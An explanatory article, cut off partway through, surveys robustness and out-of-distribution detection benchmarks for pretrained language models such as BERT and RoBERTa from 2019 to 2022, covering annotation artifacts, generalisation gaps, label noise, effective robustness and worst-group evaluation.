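# Robustness and out-of-distribution detection benchmarks for pretrained language models, 2019–2022

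## What does robustness mean for a language model, and why was it tested?

Robustness is a trained system's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from its training examples. A language model's inputs may differ in subject, style, spelling or intent. For example, a model trained to judge film reviews may be given a restaurant review, a user may type carelessly, or someone may word a question to provoke a wrong answer. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built many tests, or benchmarks, of robustness. Most of them covered pretrained transformers, a family of neural networks whose best-known members were BERT, from Google (October 2018), and RoBERTa, from Facebook AI and the University of Washington (July 2019).

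Most of these systems, unlike a chat assistant, took in one or two pieces of text and either returned a label from a fixed list or marked the words in a passage that answered a question.

### From pretraining to a single task

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT in two steps. The first, pretraining, needs no human labels. They took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of those with a blank, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document.

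The second step is fine-tuning, in which engineers add one small output layer to the pretrained network and continue training the whole network on labelled examples of one task. For a task with K labels, the network condenses the text into a vector C, and the new layer is a matrix W with one row per label. The output is softmax(CWᵀ), which turns K raw scores into K probabilities that sum to one. A model that finds answers in a passage works similarly, but its output layer scores every word in the passage as a possible start or end of the answer. Each task got its own fine-tuned copy of the network, which took no more than an hour to train on one of Google's specialised processors. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept most of this method, dropped the passage-order exercise, and trained for longer on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16.

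The probabilities a classifier assigns to its labels sum to one whatever the input, so a sentiment classifier given a recipe or a line of German will still label it positive or negative, sometimes with high confidence.

Four tasks appear again and again in the tests:

- Sentiment analysis asks whether a text is favourable. "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat" is negative.
- Natural language inference (NLI) asks whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second, the hypothesis. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors".
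- Duplicate-question detection asks whether two questions mean the same. "How do I learn to cook?" and "What is the best way to learn cooking?" do.
- Reading comprehension asks a question about a passage. If the passage states that the Coca-Cola Company bottles Barq's root beer, the answer to whether it is a Pepsi product is no.

### Scores that rose faster than expected

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine English tasks into *GLUE*, a benchmark with one leaderboard and one average score. They observed that most models of the time were built for a single task and struggled with text from other domains, and they wanted a set of tasks varied enough to reward general knowledge of language.

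The best average score on GLUE was 70.0 at launch, according to Nangia and Bowman (2019) in *Human vs. Muppet*. BERT raised it to 80.5 in October 2018, and a variant of BERT had reached 83.9 by 24 May 2019. Nangia and Bowman put human performance at 87.1. Systems passed that score within weeks, about fifteen months after GLUE's launch. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, reported a best score of 88.4 in early July 2019, concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress, and offered a harder benchmark to replace it. By comparison, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, estimate that systems took around 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to surpass it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2023 the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard.

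The human average of 87.1 needs careful interpretation because it comes from crowd workers without expertise, who saw only 20 practice examples per task. Nangia and Bowman took the majority answer of five workers on at most 500 test items. At identifying duplicate questions, BERT beat these workers by 12.6 points of F1, a score that balances missed matches against false ones. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman could not find concise instructions that matched the labels. On items where all five workers agreed, which excludes many unclear items, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to at most 500 training examples per task, its average on the full test fell to 68.5.

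SuperGLUE's human baselines have similar weaknesses. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that people and systems mostly faced different test items. On one yes/no task, people answered 3% of the test set and the systems answered all of it. They add that a system can exploit chance correlations between training and test data, which a human reader has no way of finding. Passing the human baseline therefore meant that a model had learned how these datasets were labelled better than people given brief instructions had. Results on GLUE itself hinted that this fell short of understanding. On a small set of expert-written NLI pairs testing logic and word meaning, the best systems of mid-2019 reached a correlation of 0.42 with the correct labels, against 0.80 for people.

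### What a random split leaves out

Researchers usually test a classifier on labeled texts that they picked at random from a dataset and held back from training. These texts are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data and were collected in the same way. The classifier's score on them predicts how well it will do on similar text, but is of little use for predicting how well it will do on out-of-distribution (OOD) text, which comes from a different source or was collected differently.

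Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, measured how far such scores mislead. On seven language tasks they compared a random split with a fresh sample from a similar source, such as a different news agency or a later year of the same headlines. For most tasks they used error reduction,

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b),

where p_s is the system's score and p_b that of random guessing, so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means no errors at all. The random split gave the more flattering result on all seven tasks. In the worst case a BERT-based classifier had to detect whether somebody had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence from a book. It removed about 80% of the guesser's errors on the random split and 45% on sentences from a different collection of books. Sorting news headlines by topic suffered much less, slipping from 0.68 to 0.62.

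Søgaard and colleagues also tried a deliberately harsh split, choosing test items as unlike the training items as they could find in the same data. This too gave over-optimistic estimates on four of the seven tasks. They advised collecting several independent test sets. They thought any user would expect a decent system to handle their new samples, which makes the drops in performance harder to excuse and also shows that the border between "similar" and "different" text is partly a matter of convention.

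Part of the trouble comes from how people make datasets. SNLI, a large NLI dataset, is the standard example. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how crowd workers were shown photo captions and asked to write three new sentences for each, one per label. For the caption about two dogs in a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of contradiction.

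Workers who write many such sentences fall into routines. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found the traces by computing, for every word and label,

PMI = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

which is high when a word accompanies a label more often than chance would predict. "Sleeping", "tv" and "cat" came out among the five words most closely tied to contradiction. The likely reasons are mundane: sleeping contradicts almost any activity, and many of the photographs showed dogs. These words almost never occur in an entailment example, as Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, note, and this holds for the training set and the test set alike. A model that learns "cat means contradiction" thus gains marks on the test. Researchers call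 such a pattern an annotation artifact: an accident of the dataset that predicts the label without the intended skill.

To measure how well these accidental patterns predicted the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. This should not work, because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to a premise the classifier never sees. But it scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied sources, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label. No single word explains these results, since each of the top five contradiction words appeared in at most 3.2% of contradictions. Sentence length also helped predict the label, because neutral hypotheses tended to be long.

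To test whether full NLI models used the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which the premise-blind classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models, all older than BERT, scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard-item score is far above the one in three expected from guessing, so the model had learned something about how two sentences relate, but less than its overall score of 86.5% suggested.

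Artifacts are hard to remove because no individual example is wrong. If an editor deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word starts to predict the other two labels. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't help either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier that had seen only SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI's own.

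### Two abilities, and the case for testing them

A model that relies on accidental patterns in its training data should do worse on text from elsewhere, which is unlikely to contain the same patterns. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu et al., 2020), which compared thirteen older and newer models on unfamiliar text, gives this as one reason for brittleness. The paper divides robustness into two abilities. The first is generalisation, which would let a classifier trained on film reviews judge a restaurant review correctly. It is usually measured by the generalisation gap, the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. The second is OOD detection. If the same classifier receives a newsgroup post about motorcycle parts, neither "positive" nor "negative" is a sensible answer, and the system should flag the post so that it can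 abstain or fall back on something safer. A model can have one ability without the other. For instance, it might handle new kinds of review well but still label the motorcycle post with full confidence.

The pairing has an earlier source in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists "distributional change" among five research problems connected with accidents. The paper describes a system trained on one distribution, p₀, and used on another, p\*, where few or no labels are available. The system should often perform well on p\*, and it should detect when it is performing badly. Detecting poor performance is not quite the same as OOD detection, because a system may answer an unfamiliar input correctly or a familiar one wrongly. Flagging unfamiliar inputs catches errors only to the extent that the errors occur on those inputs.

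Amodei and colleagues worried most about errors that a system makes without warning. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes, which some of them had seen in their own work. They also described a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody sends the case for human inspection, a language model that produces offensive text while rating it harmless, and a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory methods in an office. In each case, the error would do less damage if the system warned that it might be wrong.

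They were also sceptical of purely mathematical remedies. One standard approach assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs x changes but the right answer y for a given input does not, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x). Engineers can then reweight the training examples to resemble the new mix. But nobody can check the assumption without labels from the new setting, and if it is false, the system fails without warning. This is a strong reason to collect labelled text from new sources.

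Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) extended the list. Two contributors to the 2016 paper also worked on it. It treats the two abilities separately, as robustness and monitoring. Robustness means withstanding hazards, including rare events and deliberate attacks, while monitoring means identifying them. Anomaly detectors are monitoring tools that warn human operators, trigger a fail-safe, and may reveal a novel kind of misuse. Operators stop heeding a detector that raises too many false alarms, so it needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Hendrycks and colleagues also asked for tests with "wild" shifts, which cause large losses of accuracy, rather than mild ones.

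Both papers give reasons for concern, but neither measures how often text classifiers fail in this way. Later benchmarks mostly used film reviews, photo captions and encyclopedia passages, where mistakes harm nobody. Their results are relevant to the safety concern only to the extent that the same failures would occur in places like a clinic or a control room.

### The kinds of test

Researchers produced unfamiliar or difficult text in several ways. Some tests edit existing text, and the meaning of their scores depends on whether the edits change the correct answer. A model that changes its answer when the correct one stays the same has reacted to something it should have ignored, while a model that keeps its answer when the correct one changes has missed something that matters. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples, where the correct answer stays the same,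 as almost the opposite of their own contrast sets, where it usually changes. Other tests use entirely new text, with no original for comparison.

| Kind of test | Who or what makes the examples | Does the correct answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted test set | Researchers divide a dataset by source or topic, or pair two similar datasets | No original; each text has its own answer |
| OOD detection set | Researchers borrow texts from unrelated datasets | None of the labels need apply; the system should flag the text |
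| Challenge set | Researchers write or generate examples aimed at a suspected weakness | Usually no original; each example has its own answer |
| Contrast set | Experts, ideally the dataset's own makers, edit test examples slightly | Usually yes |
| Behavioural checklist | Testers write short cases and templates, which software fills in | Depends on the behaviour under test |
| Adversarially written questions | People write against a live model; in Adversarial NLI, others check the answers | No original; each question has its own answer |
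| Adversarial GLUE | Mostly algorithms, and some people, alter GLUE examples or write new ones | Meant to stay the same where an example is altered |
| Typos and dialect | Software or people change spelling, wording or grammar | Meant to stay the same |

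## Do pretrained transformers lose less accuracy when the text changes?

The most direct test of generalisation is to train a model on text from one source and score it on text from another. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2020 with seven datasets and found that pretrained transformers' scores usually fell less than those of older language models, and sometimes did not fall at all. Their results support this well for film reviews and for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other datasets provide weaker evidence, because some of the shifts were too mild to lower most models' scores, some datasets had no older model for comparison, and one apparent gap came mostly from a harder test set.

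### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test models on simple, natural shifts in text because they thought adversarial examples often had little to do with performance in ordinary use. They used only existing text. They split a dataset by source if it recorded where each text came from, and they paired two film-review datasets with each other.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Parts between which the text shifts |
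|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Whether a film review is favourable | Short reviews by experts; full-length reviews by the public |
| Yelp | Whether a restaurant review is favourable | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants |
| Amazon | The star rating of a product review, from 1 to 5 | Five categories of clothing and shoes; music; films |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning | Two sets of news sentences; two sets of captions |
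| ReCoRD | The answer to a question about a news article | CNN; Daily Mail |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Telephone conversations; face-to-face conversations; letters |

The models got no examples from the new source to adapt to. The simplest was a bag of words, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Six others used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Hendrycks and colleagues took these from two existing collections, word2vec and GloVe. For each collection, they built one model that averaged the embeddings, one that used an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory, and one that used a convolutional network, which looks for informative short phrases. For reading comprehension, they used Document QA, an older question-answering system, with GloVe embeddings.

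The pretrained transformers were BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a slimmed-down version of BERT), and DistilBERT (a small model trained to imitate BERT). The study included no transformers without pretraining, so it cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of the transformer design.

### From image captions to video captions

The clearest result comes from STS-B, a set of English sentence pairs that *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017) selected from the competitions of 2012 to 2017. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021) explains that each pair has a similarity score from 0, for completely dissimilar sentences, to 5, for sentences with the same meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how well a model's scores correlated with these scores. On their scale, 100 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

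An LSTM with word2vec embeddings, trained on pairs of image captions, scored 75.7 on other image captions and 38.3 on descriptions of videos. RoBERTa went from 94.2 to 94.3. Averaged GloVe embeddings did worst, falling from 61.2 to 6.1. The shift is slight to a human reader, since both sets describe things that somebody saw.

News text was harder. The models were trained on pairs of headlines and tested on MSRpar, which *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings* (2015) lists as newswire. RoBERTa fell from 91.3 to 75.5, a loss of 15.8 points, and BERT Large fell from 88.3 to 63.6. The LSTM fell from 66.2 to −1.9, which means its scores were almost uncorrelated with the human ones. When RoBERTa was trained on MSRpar and tested on headlines, it lost only 2.9 points. A pretrained transformer can therefore keep a large lead over older models and still score far below its in-distribution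 result.

Some of the transformers' lead on STS-B may come from a difference in how the models process sentence pairs. BERT in its standard form processes both sentences together, whereas the older models encoded each sentence separately and then compared the results.

Models that score similarly on film reviews like those they were trained on can differ widely on other film reviews. After training on IMDb, the word2vec LSTM scored 89.9% on other IMDb reviews and BERT Base scored 91.8%, a gap of about two points. On SST-2's short expert reviews, the LSTM scored 63.7% and BERT Base 87.6%, a gap of about 24 points. The transformers' advantage was less consistent when models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. A convolutional network with GloVe embeddings lost 3.8 points, less than BERT Base (4.4) or BERT Large (5.3) but more than RoBERTa (2.8).

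### Mild shifts and hard test sets

The Yelp reviews were a weak test of the models. In twelve shifts from one cuisine to another, no pretrained transformer lost more than 2.8 points of accuracy, but the convolutional network with word2vec embeddings never lost more than 2.6. Only the cruder models had large drops, such as the 9.9 points that averaged GloVe embeddings lost between American and Chinese restaurants. Nearly all the Yelp accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests test sets of about 500 reviews. If so, a difference of two points is only ten reviews, and we can conclude little from which models gained or lost accuracy.

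After training on MNLI's telephone conversations, BERT Base scored 81.4% on the same source, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa's three scores were within 0.6 points of each other. These results are good, but Hendrycks and colleagues report MNLI scores only for pretrained models, so we can't conclude from them that an older model would have done worse. The same is true of Amazon, where they report only BERT Base. It did well between closely related categories, such as men's and women's clothing, but poorly when trained on baby clothes and tested on music.

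Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, also objected to the film reviews. They averaged the text embeddings in each of seven sentiment datasets and measured how similar the averages were, on a scale where 100 means identical. SST and IMDb scored 84.62, the third highest of the 21 pairs. In their view, such an overlap makes in-distribution and out-of-distribution text hard to distinguish and makes models look more robust than they are. The objection is fair with regard to subject matter, but the word2vec LSTM still lost 26.3 points between these two datasets, so the shift was not easy for every model. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), which also tested newer and larger models, concludes more generally that researchers are unlikely to learn much more from the popular splits.

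Yuan and colleagues built a replacement benchmark that favored datasets on which a trained model did worst. For sentiment, they trained T5, a pretrained transformer, on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.94% on Amazon and 92.69% on IMDb, but 47.38% on DynaSent, which includes sentences people wrote to mislead a model. They took the low score as evidence that robustness remains a serious problem.

A low score on a new dataset can have another cause, however. The new text may simply be harder, even for a model trained on it. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate this with a thought experiment. A model scores 90 on its own source, A, and 75 on two others, B and C. By the usual measure it has lost 15 points on each. Suppose that the same model would have scored 80 on B if it had trained on B, and 70 on C if it had trained on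 C. Then it falls only 5 points short of what was achievable on B, and on C it does better than a model trained there. Calderon and colleagues therefore use two measures:

source drop = (score on the source after training on the source) − (score on the target after training on the source)

target drop = (score on the target after training on the target) − (score on the target after training on the source)

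The source drop is the ordinary generalisation gap. It equals the target drop plus the difference between the two in-distribution scores, and that difference does not depend on how well the model handles a change in text. Calculating the target drop requires labelled training data from the new source, which developers often lack.

Calderon and colleagues calculated the source drop and the target drop for 21 models, seven tasks and more than 14,000 shifts. For fine-tuned models on NLI, differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop and 6% of the variation in the target drop. For sentiment, the figures were 34% and 8%. They concluded that a large source drop often means that the target is hard, and that studies of deliberately difficult test sets exaggerate the problem. This applies to a benchmark like that of Yuan and colleagues, which selects for large drops.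 Calderon and colleagues also found that when the new text is easier, a model may show no source drop and still do worse than one trained on that text.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on both sides of several shifts, so their figures are enough to work out the target drops as well.

| Shift | Model | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions to video captions | LSTM (word2vec) | 37.4 | 47.6 |
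| | RoBERTa | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Headlines to MSRpar | LSTM (word2vec) | 68.1 | 48.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 15.8 | 11.3 |
| SST-2 to IMDb | Convolutional network (GloVe) | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| CNN to Daily Mail | Document QA | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| | RoBERTa | −0.7 | 0.8 |

The results on news articles support Calderon and colleagues' warning. After training on CNN articles, Document QA scored 39.0% on CNN and 29.7% on the Daily Mail, while RoBERTa did slightly better on the Daily Mail than on CNN. But Document QA scored only 30.8% on the Daily Mail even when trained on it, and by the target drop the two models are almost level. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that scores on this dataset depended more on the test set than on the training set, and suggested that one test set was harder. RoBERTa is far more accurate on both sources, but these results do not show that it generalises better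 from one to the other.

After the correction, the transformers keep their advantage on the other three shifts, and on two of them it grows. Video captions were the easier set for the LSTM, so its source drop understated how badly it did. The convolutional network had a small source drop on film reviews but a target drop of ten points. These figures are rough, because a target drop also depends on how much training data each source provides. Calderon and colleagues equalised the amounts in their own benchmark, but SST-2 and IMDb differ in size.

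### Size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT had generalisation gaps much like those of the smaller ones, whereas in image recognition larger models had tended to have smaller gaps. On the shift from headlines to MSRpar, BERT Large scored lower than BERT Base, 63.6 against 69.9. Three years later, Calderon and colleagues found that within a family of fine-tuned models, larger ones generally had smaller drops, most clearly in classification. Their study covers many more shifts and probably deserves more weight on this point.

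Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that distillation, which produced DistilBERT, can reduce robustness. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points between CNN and the Daily Mail, while BERT Base lost 6.6, but their target drops were much closer, at 1.9 and 1.5. On MNLI, DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on letters while BERT Base gained 0.9, but between restaurant cuisines DistilBERT was as robust as the larger models. These results are weak evidence that distillation does harm. The advice to test compressed models on unfamiliar text still holds, because the in-distribution score may not show a loss of robustness.

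RoBERTa was usually the most robust model, and Hendrycks and colleagues attributed this to its larger and more varied pretraining data. But RoBERTa's training also differed from BERT Large's in other ways, so comparing the two models cannot establish the cause.

They were more cautious about why pretrained transformers as a group did better. They rejected higher accuracy as the explanation, since it had not reliably reduced the gap in their own work or in earlier studies. Varied pretraining text might help, as varied training images had in image recognition. The amount of text might also help, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion tokens and GloVe on about 840 billion.

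Those two figures measure rather different things. GloVe turns its text into one fixed list of numbers per word, the same in every sentence, so a model built on it must learn how words combine from the labelled examples of a single task, while BERT learns much of this before it sees a label. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the training method might matter, for this reason or another, but left the question to future work. Similar self-supervised training, which needs no human labels, had made image classifiers more robust.

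### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested how well models cope with wrong training labels. They used ten of the same models as the 2020 study and two of the same datasets, SST-2 and IMDb. They flipped 0, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the training labels between positive and negative, left the test reviews unchanged, and reported that transformers were less robust than older models to this noise. Real datasets do contain wrong labels, because annotators make mistakes or misread instructions. The finding appears to contradict the 2020 result, but it has little bearing on how models handle unfamiliar text.

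The conclusion also depends on an unusual score. Mishra and colleagues' measure, MRAP, is roughly the change in the share of flipped labels divided by the resulting change in accuracy, averaged over the noise levels. A model whose accuracy barely changes therefore scores high, even if that accuracy is low. LSTMs scored 245, the simplest models 136, transformers 110 and convolutional networks 87. The best single model by this measure added up word2vec embeddings. Its highest accuracy was 80.8% with clean labels and 80.5% with 30% of them flipped. RoBERTa fell from 94.9% to 88.7%, losing more accuracy but remaining more accurate at both noise levels.

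The accuracies are erratic. Another table in the paper gives RoBERTa 69.8% at the same 30% noise level, and in a summary by model family, the LSTMs outscore the transformers at that level, 82.9% to 80.4%. With half the labels flipped, every model scored about 50% because the labels no longer carried any information. With two labels, flipping 70% is equivalent to flipping 30% and swapping the label names, and most models' accuracy recovered at that level. RoBERTa stayed at 50.9% but reached 94.0% when 90% of the labels were flipped, which looks more like a failed training run than a property of the model.

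Pretrained transformers did better in other experiments with wrong labels. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. Corrupting 30% of the labels lowered its performance by only 0.9%, provided that training stopped in time. BERT first learned the general patterns, then changed little for several rounds of training before it began to memorise the errors. A copy of BERT without pretraining had no such period of little change. This is better evidence for the value of pretraining than anything in the 2020 comparison, though it concerns a different kind of robustness. RoBERTa resisted the errors better than BERT, whereas Mishra and colleagues had ranked it below BERT Base.

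The two groups also disagree on whether a transformer can help find the wrong labels. Mishra and colleagues trained simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal representations, expecting them to get the flipped examples wrong. With 10% of labels flipped, the proportion of flipped examples was about the same among the hard items as among the easy ones. Tänzer and colleagues used BERT's error on each training example after brief fine-tuning. Splitting the examples into two sets by that error identified the wrong labels with an F1 score above 90%.

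Results vary between studies partly because of when training stops. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, flipped labels in IMDb and stopped training when accuracy peaked on a held-out set that also contained wrong labels. BERT scored 94.0% with clean labels, 92.1% with 20% of labels flipped and 85.9% with 40% flipped. When they continued training until the model had fitted its training data, it scored 65.1% with 40% flipped.

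Randomly flipped labels may be easier for a model to handle than systematic errors, because it can learn the correct labels despite scattered mistakes but also learns any pattern in the mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also used news headlines in Hausa, a West African language, which simple keyword rules had labelled by topic. About half the labels were wrong, and the errors were systematic. For example, the rules often labelled political stories "Nigeria". A multilingual version of BERT scored 83.6% after training on human labels and 47.0% after training on these. With random errors in 70% of the labels of an English news dataset, BERT had still reached 85.5%. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) therefore omits random flips and tests only more realistic errors.

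## Does the advantage hold across other tasks, sources and years?

Hendrycks and colleagues got their clearest results on film reviews and sentence pairs. Other researchers built larger tests from exam questions, online comments and news from later years, and pretrained transformers usually lost accuracy on these too. On question answering, transformers scored higher than older models on unfamiliar text, but their higher scores on familiar text predicted most of that lead.

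### Answering questions about new kinds of passage

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which ten teams built systems that find the answer to a question within a passage. The organisers converted 18 datasets to one format. Teams trained their systems on six, saw sample questions from another six, and did not know what the last six were. The training passages came from Wikipedia, news articles and web searches, while the twelve test datasets included film plots, school textbooks, English exams and transcribed lectures. The score was F1, which here measures the word overlap between a system's answer and an accepted answer.

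The organisers' own system, based on BERT Large, scored 76.3 on new questions from the six training datasets and 61.8 on the other twelve. The winning system, Baidu's D-Net, scored 84.1 and 72.5. It combined two newer pretrained transformers, XLNet and ERNIE 2.0. In general, the systems that did best on familiar datasets also did best on unfamiliar ones, and the top three all used XLNet. Training a model to hide which dataset a question came from, as one team did, mattered much less, adding 1.9 points to BERT Base but only 0.4 to BERT Large.

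Fisch and colleagues also trained BERT Large on some labelled questions from each of six test datasets. Its average score on those datasets rose by 4.6 points, to about 62, but D-Net scored 68.9 without training on any of those questions. A better pretrained model helped more than a small amount of training data from the new source.

The cause of the drops in this competition is hard to identify because the datasets differ in their passages, their question writers and how questions were matched to passages. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) report in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* that even human scores differ by about 10 points between two of the training datasets. They therefore changed only the source of the passages. They repeated the procedure used to build SQuAD, a dataset of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, with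 the same instructions and similar passage lengths. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions.

| Source of new passages | Average F1 lost by models | Average F1 lost by people | F1 gained on new passages per point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
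| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The small loss on new Wikipedia passages means that years of competition on one test set had not made its scores misleading for similar text. The large losses on Reddit and Amazon are harder to dismiss than those in the MRQA competition, because the researchers themselves could still answer the questions. They had practised on 500 examples, so they were a stronger baseline than the crowd workers used for GLUE. Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new questions needed different types of answer or more reasoning, but these differences explained little of the models' losses.

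### Effective robustness

BERT Large scored 11.9 points lower on the Amazon reviews than on SQuAD (80.8 versus 92.7), while BiDAF, an older model, scored 21.0 points lower (56.2 versus 77.2). BERT Large's smaller drop may not be due to pretraining itself. Across all the models, each extra point on SQuAD came with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon, so the drop tends to shrink as models improve, whatever the reason for the improvement.

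Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers plot many models by their in-distribution and OOD scores, fit a line, and measure how far a model lies above or below it:

effective robustness = OOD score − OOD score predicted from the in-distribution score

As an invented example, suppose that the line is: predicted OOD score = 1.2 × in-distribution score − 30.

| Invented model | In-distribution score | OOD score | Raw gap | Predicted OOD score | Effective robustness |
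|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 66 | 14 | 66 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 78 | 12 | 78 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 58 | 12 | 54 | +4 |

B has a smaller gap than A only because it is more accurate overall. C has the same gap as B but does four points better than expected for a model of its accuracy. The measure also solves much of the difficulty problem Calderon and colleagues raised, since a harder test set lowers the whole line and leaves a model's distance from it about the same. However, it only compares models with one another, so if they all fail in the same way, they all score zero. A high score also doesn't make a model the best choice, since C is the least accurate of the three on the new text.

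The published SQuAD scores allow a rough check of whether BERT's smaller gap reflects more than its accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that the trend was straighter on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100. On that scale, a line through BiDAF and an improved version of it predicts a score of about 81.5 on Amazon for BERT Large, which scored 80.8. The line rests on only two models, and the improved version used word representations from a pretrained LSTM, but the comparison shows no sign of extra robustness. Film reviews gave a different result. The word2vec LSTM nearly matched BERT Base on IMDb but fell far behind it on SST-2, a difference that in-distribution accuracy can't explain.

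*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the measure to more than 350 models. It used SQuAD as the in-distribution test and averaged the scores on 15 other datasets, including the four new ones from Miller and colleagues. All the models were transformers, so the study compares types of transformer and ways of adapting them, but not older designs.

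Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD to mark the answer in the passage fell close to a single line. Neither their design nor their size made a consistent difference. Updating only a small part of the network did not help, nor did RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to improve robustness.

Models that had no SQuAD training did lie above the line. Some were given only the passage and the question (zero-shot), and others were also given a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning). When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, effective robustness fell.

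This result follows partly from the set-up, because SQuAD is not really in-distribution for a model that never trained on it. Such a model has no advantage from training on SQuAD that it could lose on other datasets. The best fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher than the best in-context model on SQuAD, but about the same on the other datasets. A developer choosing between those two for unfamiliar passages would have had little reason to prefer either.

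More varied training data helped in at least one case. Miller and colleagues tested models trained on six datasets for the MRQA competition, and found that Apple's entry, Delphi, was well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many other entries were not.

### Averages that hide failures

An average score can also hide poor results for a small group of people. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of shifted datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, includes 450,000 online comments for testing toxicity classifiers. Crowd workers marked whether each comment was toxic and which demographic groups it mentioned. The test divides the comments into 16 groups by the identity mentioned and whether they are toxic, and reports a classifier's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

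Suppose that 2% of the test comments are harmless and mention a particular religion, and that a classifier wrongly flags half of them as toxic. This lowers its average accuracy by only one percentage point, but its worst-group accuracy is at most 50%. The split by toxicity matters because a classifier could be equally accurate for two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other.

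WILDS also includes Amazon reviews, split by reviewer. Models train on reviews by 5,008 people and predict the star ratings given by 1,334 others (*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2023). The score is the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, so the model does worse than this for only about a tenth of them. The question-answering studies report averages for whole datasets, which can't show whether the errors fall mainly on certain kinds of writer.

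### Wider and harder collections

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended this kind of testing to eight GLUE tasks. They trained models on GLUE's data and tested them on 15 other datasets with the same labels. For example, a model trained on the short film reviews in SST-2 had to judge reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian online shop Flipkart.

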